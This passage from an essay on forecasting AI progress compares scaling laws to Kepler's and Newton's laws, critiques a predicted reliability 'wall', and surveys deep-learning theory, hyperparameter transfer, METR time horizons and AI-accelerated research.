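A similar argument had already failed in the other direction. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes "reasonably compelling arguments" that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring 50% horizons of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over 2 hours. The doubling time did shorten, from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, but there was no jump. Both arguments named a real mechanism, but neither included a measured relationship between the amount of reinforcement learning and the length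 of tasks. Without one, forecasters can use a mechanism to predict the direction of a change but can only guess its size and date.

### Kepler before Newton

Many scientific laws worked before anyone could explain them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) puts scaling laws in the same category as the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm.

Johannes Kepler's third law, from 1619, is a power law that he found in astronomical observations:

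orbital period ∝ (distance from the Sun)^1.5

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so Kepler's third law gives it an orbital period of 5.2^1.5, or 11.9, years. The law also works outside the range of Kepler's data. Saturn, the most distant planet he knew, is at 9.5 times the Earth's distance. Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, is at 19.2, and the formula correctly gives 84 years.

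Kepler also had a theory, and it was wrong. He believed the spacing of the planets followed from nesting the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, inside one another. Someone in 1620 who used his curve and ignored his theory would have made good predictions.

Isaac Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, nevertheless added something that more planets could not have. It showed that the coefficient depends on mass:

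orbital period ∝ distance^1.5 ÷ √(mass of the Sun + mass of the planet)

Kepler's version of the law leaves out the planet's mass. For Jupiter, which is about a thousandth as heavy as the Sun, this makes the calculated twelve-year orbit wrong by two days. Newton's version also applies to moons, so astronomers could use the orbits of Jupiter's moons to work out how heavy Jupiter is. No one can do anything comparable with the constants A and B in the Chinchilla formula.

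Newton's theory also helped astronomers learn from its failed predictions. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of that position. The theory's success later made good astronomers confident of something false. Le Verrier tried the same method on a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and predicted a planet inside it, which astronomers named Vulcan. Several reported seeing it, but it does not exist. The discrepancy came from a flaw in Newton's theory, which Albert Einstein corrected in 1915.

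Climate scientists, like Le Verrier, use physics to find the cause of an error, as when they divide the excess warming in Hansen's Scenario B between wrong inputs and a model that was too sensitive. Researchers who study scaling laws can also run the experiment again, which astronomers and climate scientists cannot do. Porian and colleagues traced Kaplan's wrong exponent to its sources with over 900 training runs and no theory of learning. This is a strong argument against the need for theory, at least for small models, but it is weaker for the largest ones, which a developer can afford to train only once.

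### A wall that has not appeared

The physicists Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi used scaling exponents to predict a limit in *The wall confronting large language models* (2025). They argue that the exponents are so small that making language models reliable enough for scientific work is intractable. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting an error to a tenth takes ten billion times the resources. They suggest the cause is the process by which a network turns simple, bell-shaped randomness into complicated outputs, which gives the network much of its learning power but also makes large errors pile up.

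Part of the wall comes from the choice of exponent. Values of 0.1 and below describe the whole loss, including the irreducible part. The compute exponent for the reducible part alone is about 1/6, so cutting that part to a tenth takes about a million times the compute, compared with ten billion times for an exponent of 0.1.

The larger problem is that reliability has improved much faster than such exponents predict. Suppose a task consists of many steps, each with the same small chance p of a fatal mistake. The model then completes n steps without a fatal mistake with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 50% when n is about 0.69 ÷ p. Making the 50% horizon 17 times as long therefore requires dividing p by 17. Horizons grew by about that much in the 15 months between GPT-5 and METR's November 2026 update. If p fell with resources at an exponent of 0.1, this would have taken 17^10, or about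 two trillion, times the resources. Compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, or 7 to 8 times over 15 months.

Real tasks are less tidy than this, and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, which is one way around the limit. Developers made models more reliable by rewarding them for finished tasks and by letting them test and correct their own output. Neither method requires a much lower loss on the next token.

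A narrower claim still holds, that pre-training alone is an expensive way to reach very high reliability. Nobody has tested the highest levels of reliability well. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. Coveney and Succi took a fitted exponent, added a mechanism and concluded that progress would be intractable, but the exponent described only one of the ways models improve.

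### How near is a theory of deep learning?

Simon and 13 colleagues think a proper theory is on its way. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe how forces move objects. In this analogy, the object is the full set of a network's parameters, and each training step moves it a little. They want the theory to start from the rules of training, make numerical predictions and come with a clear account of where it stops working.

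They are optimistic mainly because code specifies a network completely, a point Nguyen also makes. Researchers can also record every parameter at every step of training. In their words, the obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*".

This seems right about the network but too optimistic about the text it is trained on. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". Knowing the rules of training exactly without being able to characterize the data is like having the equations for radiation without the absorption spectrum of carbon dioxide. The competing derivations of scaling exponents differ mainly in how much the data distribution matters.

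What the programme has so far is a set of simplified networks that theorists can solve. In a deep linear network, they remove every non-linear operation, so that the network only multiplies its input by one table of numbers after another. Under suitable starting conditions, each pattern in the data is then learned separately. In the two-layer case, if s is the strength of a pattern in the data and a is how much of it the network has learned, then, in suitable units of time,

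rate of change of a = 2a × (s − a)

While a is close to zero, it barely changes. Then it rises quickly and levels off at s. A pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn, so the network learns the strongest patterns first, often in visible steps. The equation helps to explain why real networks also tend to learn simple things before complicated ones, but it describes a network that can only compute linear formulas.

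Another simplification is to imagine a network of infinite width. In the first version that theorists studied, each parameter barely moves during training, which makes the mathematics easy. But the network then never learns features, and the theory often predicts that it needs far more data than real networks do. Changing how the size of the output depends on the width gives an infinite network that does learn features. Infinite depth also has two versions, which lead transformers to different solutions. Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which version matters more.

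Their list of ten open problems includes predicting scaling laws, so the programme does not yet offer the loss curve a forecaster would want, one calculated before anyone trains a model. They compare its position to that of steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. In both cases the machines came first and the theory later improved them.

### Tune small, train large

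One piece of this theory, hyperparameter transfer, is already in use. Before training, a developer has to choose hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust. The best values for a small model are usually wrong for a large one, and trying many values on the large one costs too much. Hyperparameter transfer sets up networks so that the best values stay the same as the width grows.

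The idea comes from considering a single unit in the network, which multiplies the signal from each of m units in the layer below by a parameter and adds up the results.

1. Before training, the parameters are random, so the signals partly cancel and their sum grows only as √m. Starting with parameters of size 1/√m keeps the sum steady.
2. Training changes the parameters in a coordinated way. These changes do not cancel, so their combined effect grows as m.
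3. With the same learning rate, a network four times as wide therefore changes four times as much at each step, and training may become unstable. Dividing the learning rate by four restores the balance.

The third step assumes the usual training method, which changes each parameter by about the same amount however steep the slope of the loss. Other layers need different rules. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived the full set, called the maximal update parameterization, from the infinite network that learns features.

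Yang, Hu and colleagues tested it in 2022 by tuning a model with 40 million parameters and using the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run. This is derivation in the strict sense, because nobody fitted the factor of 1/m to a series of large models.

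Transfer also makes fitted laws more trustworthy. Part of Kaplan's error came from settings that suited large models better than small ones, which changed the slope of the curve. If every model in a series is equally well tuned, the curve is more likely to stay straight.

How much of this success is due to the theory is open to dispute. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), Everett, Xiao and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models with up to 27 billion parameters. They found that settings also transfer under the other common ways of setting up a network, if each layer's learning rate is scaled correctly, and that one of these did better than the maximal update parameterization. The earlier theory's assumptions would often have excluded the best rule for scaling the learning rate. These results don't contradict the general idea, but developers who relied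 on the derivation alone would have missed the better method, which took an enormous number of experiments to find.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that developers still train networks with methods found "largely through trial and error" and that theory plays little role in daily practice. For example, the team behind Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had no theory that predicted the jumps in its loss, and repaired the model by experiment. One widely used rule for scaling settings and a better understanding of toy networks are modest practical results for decades of work, though they are more than the field had in 2020.

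### What a theory of loss would leave open

Even if the theory were complete and gave the exact loss of any network on any text, forecasts of AI progress would still need at least three other things.

Forecasters would need to know the amount of compute, which depends on power plants, chip factories and investors. With a scaling exponent of 1/6, 125-fold growth in compute by 2030 would remove 55% of the reducible loss, and 3,000-fold growth would remove 74%.

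New methods are a bigger difficulty, with no close parallel in the climate. Carbon dioxide will absorb the same wavelengths in 2050 as it does now, but developers may train models in 2030 by methods nobody has invented yet. The pace of invention may itself depend on AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

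*AI 2027* built this feedback into its model. It described the mechanism correctly but got the numbers wrong. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, even though the scenario's curve for task length was far too steep.

The last missing piece is the step from loss to ability, which may be the hardest. Even the step from test scores to useful work is uncertain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their employees' use of AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate for real work is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter.

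Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation, which is well above the roughly 7 hours that METR's later result suggests. Some may come from impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. METR similarly points out that if 2% of the tasks in a test are broken, no model can score 99%, so even a very reliable model will have a 99% horizon of zero. Likewise, if more than a fifth of the requests in an office are too vague for anyone to fulfil, the 80% horizon there is a poor measure of the AI's ability.

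But part of the gap is real. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that score highest on its capabilities index. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models are improving even on this kind of task, for which METR's rating rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

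Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. Two models with the same loss on the same text could therefore have very different abilities, depending on which tasks their developers could reward.
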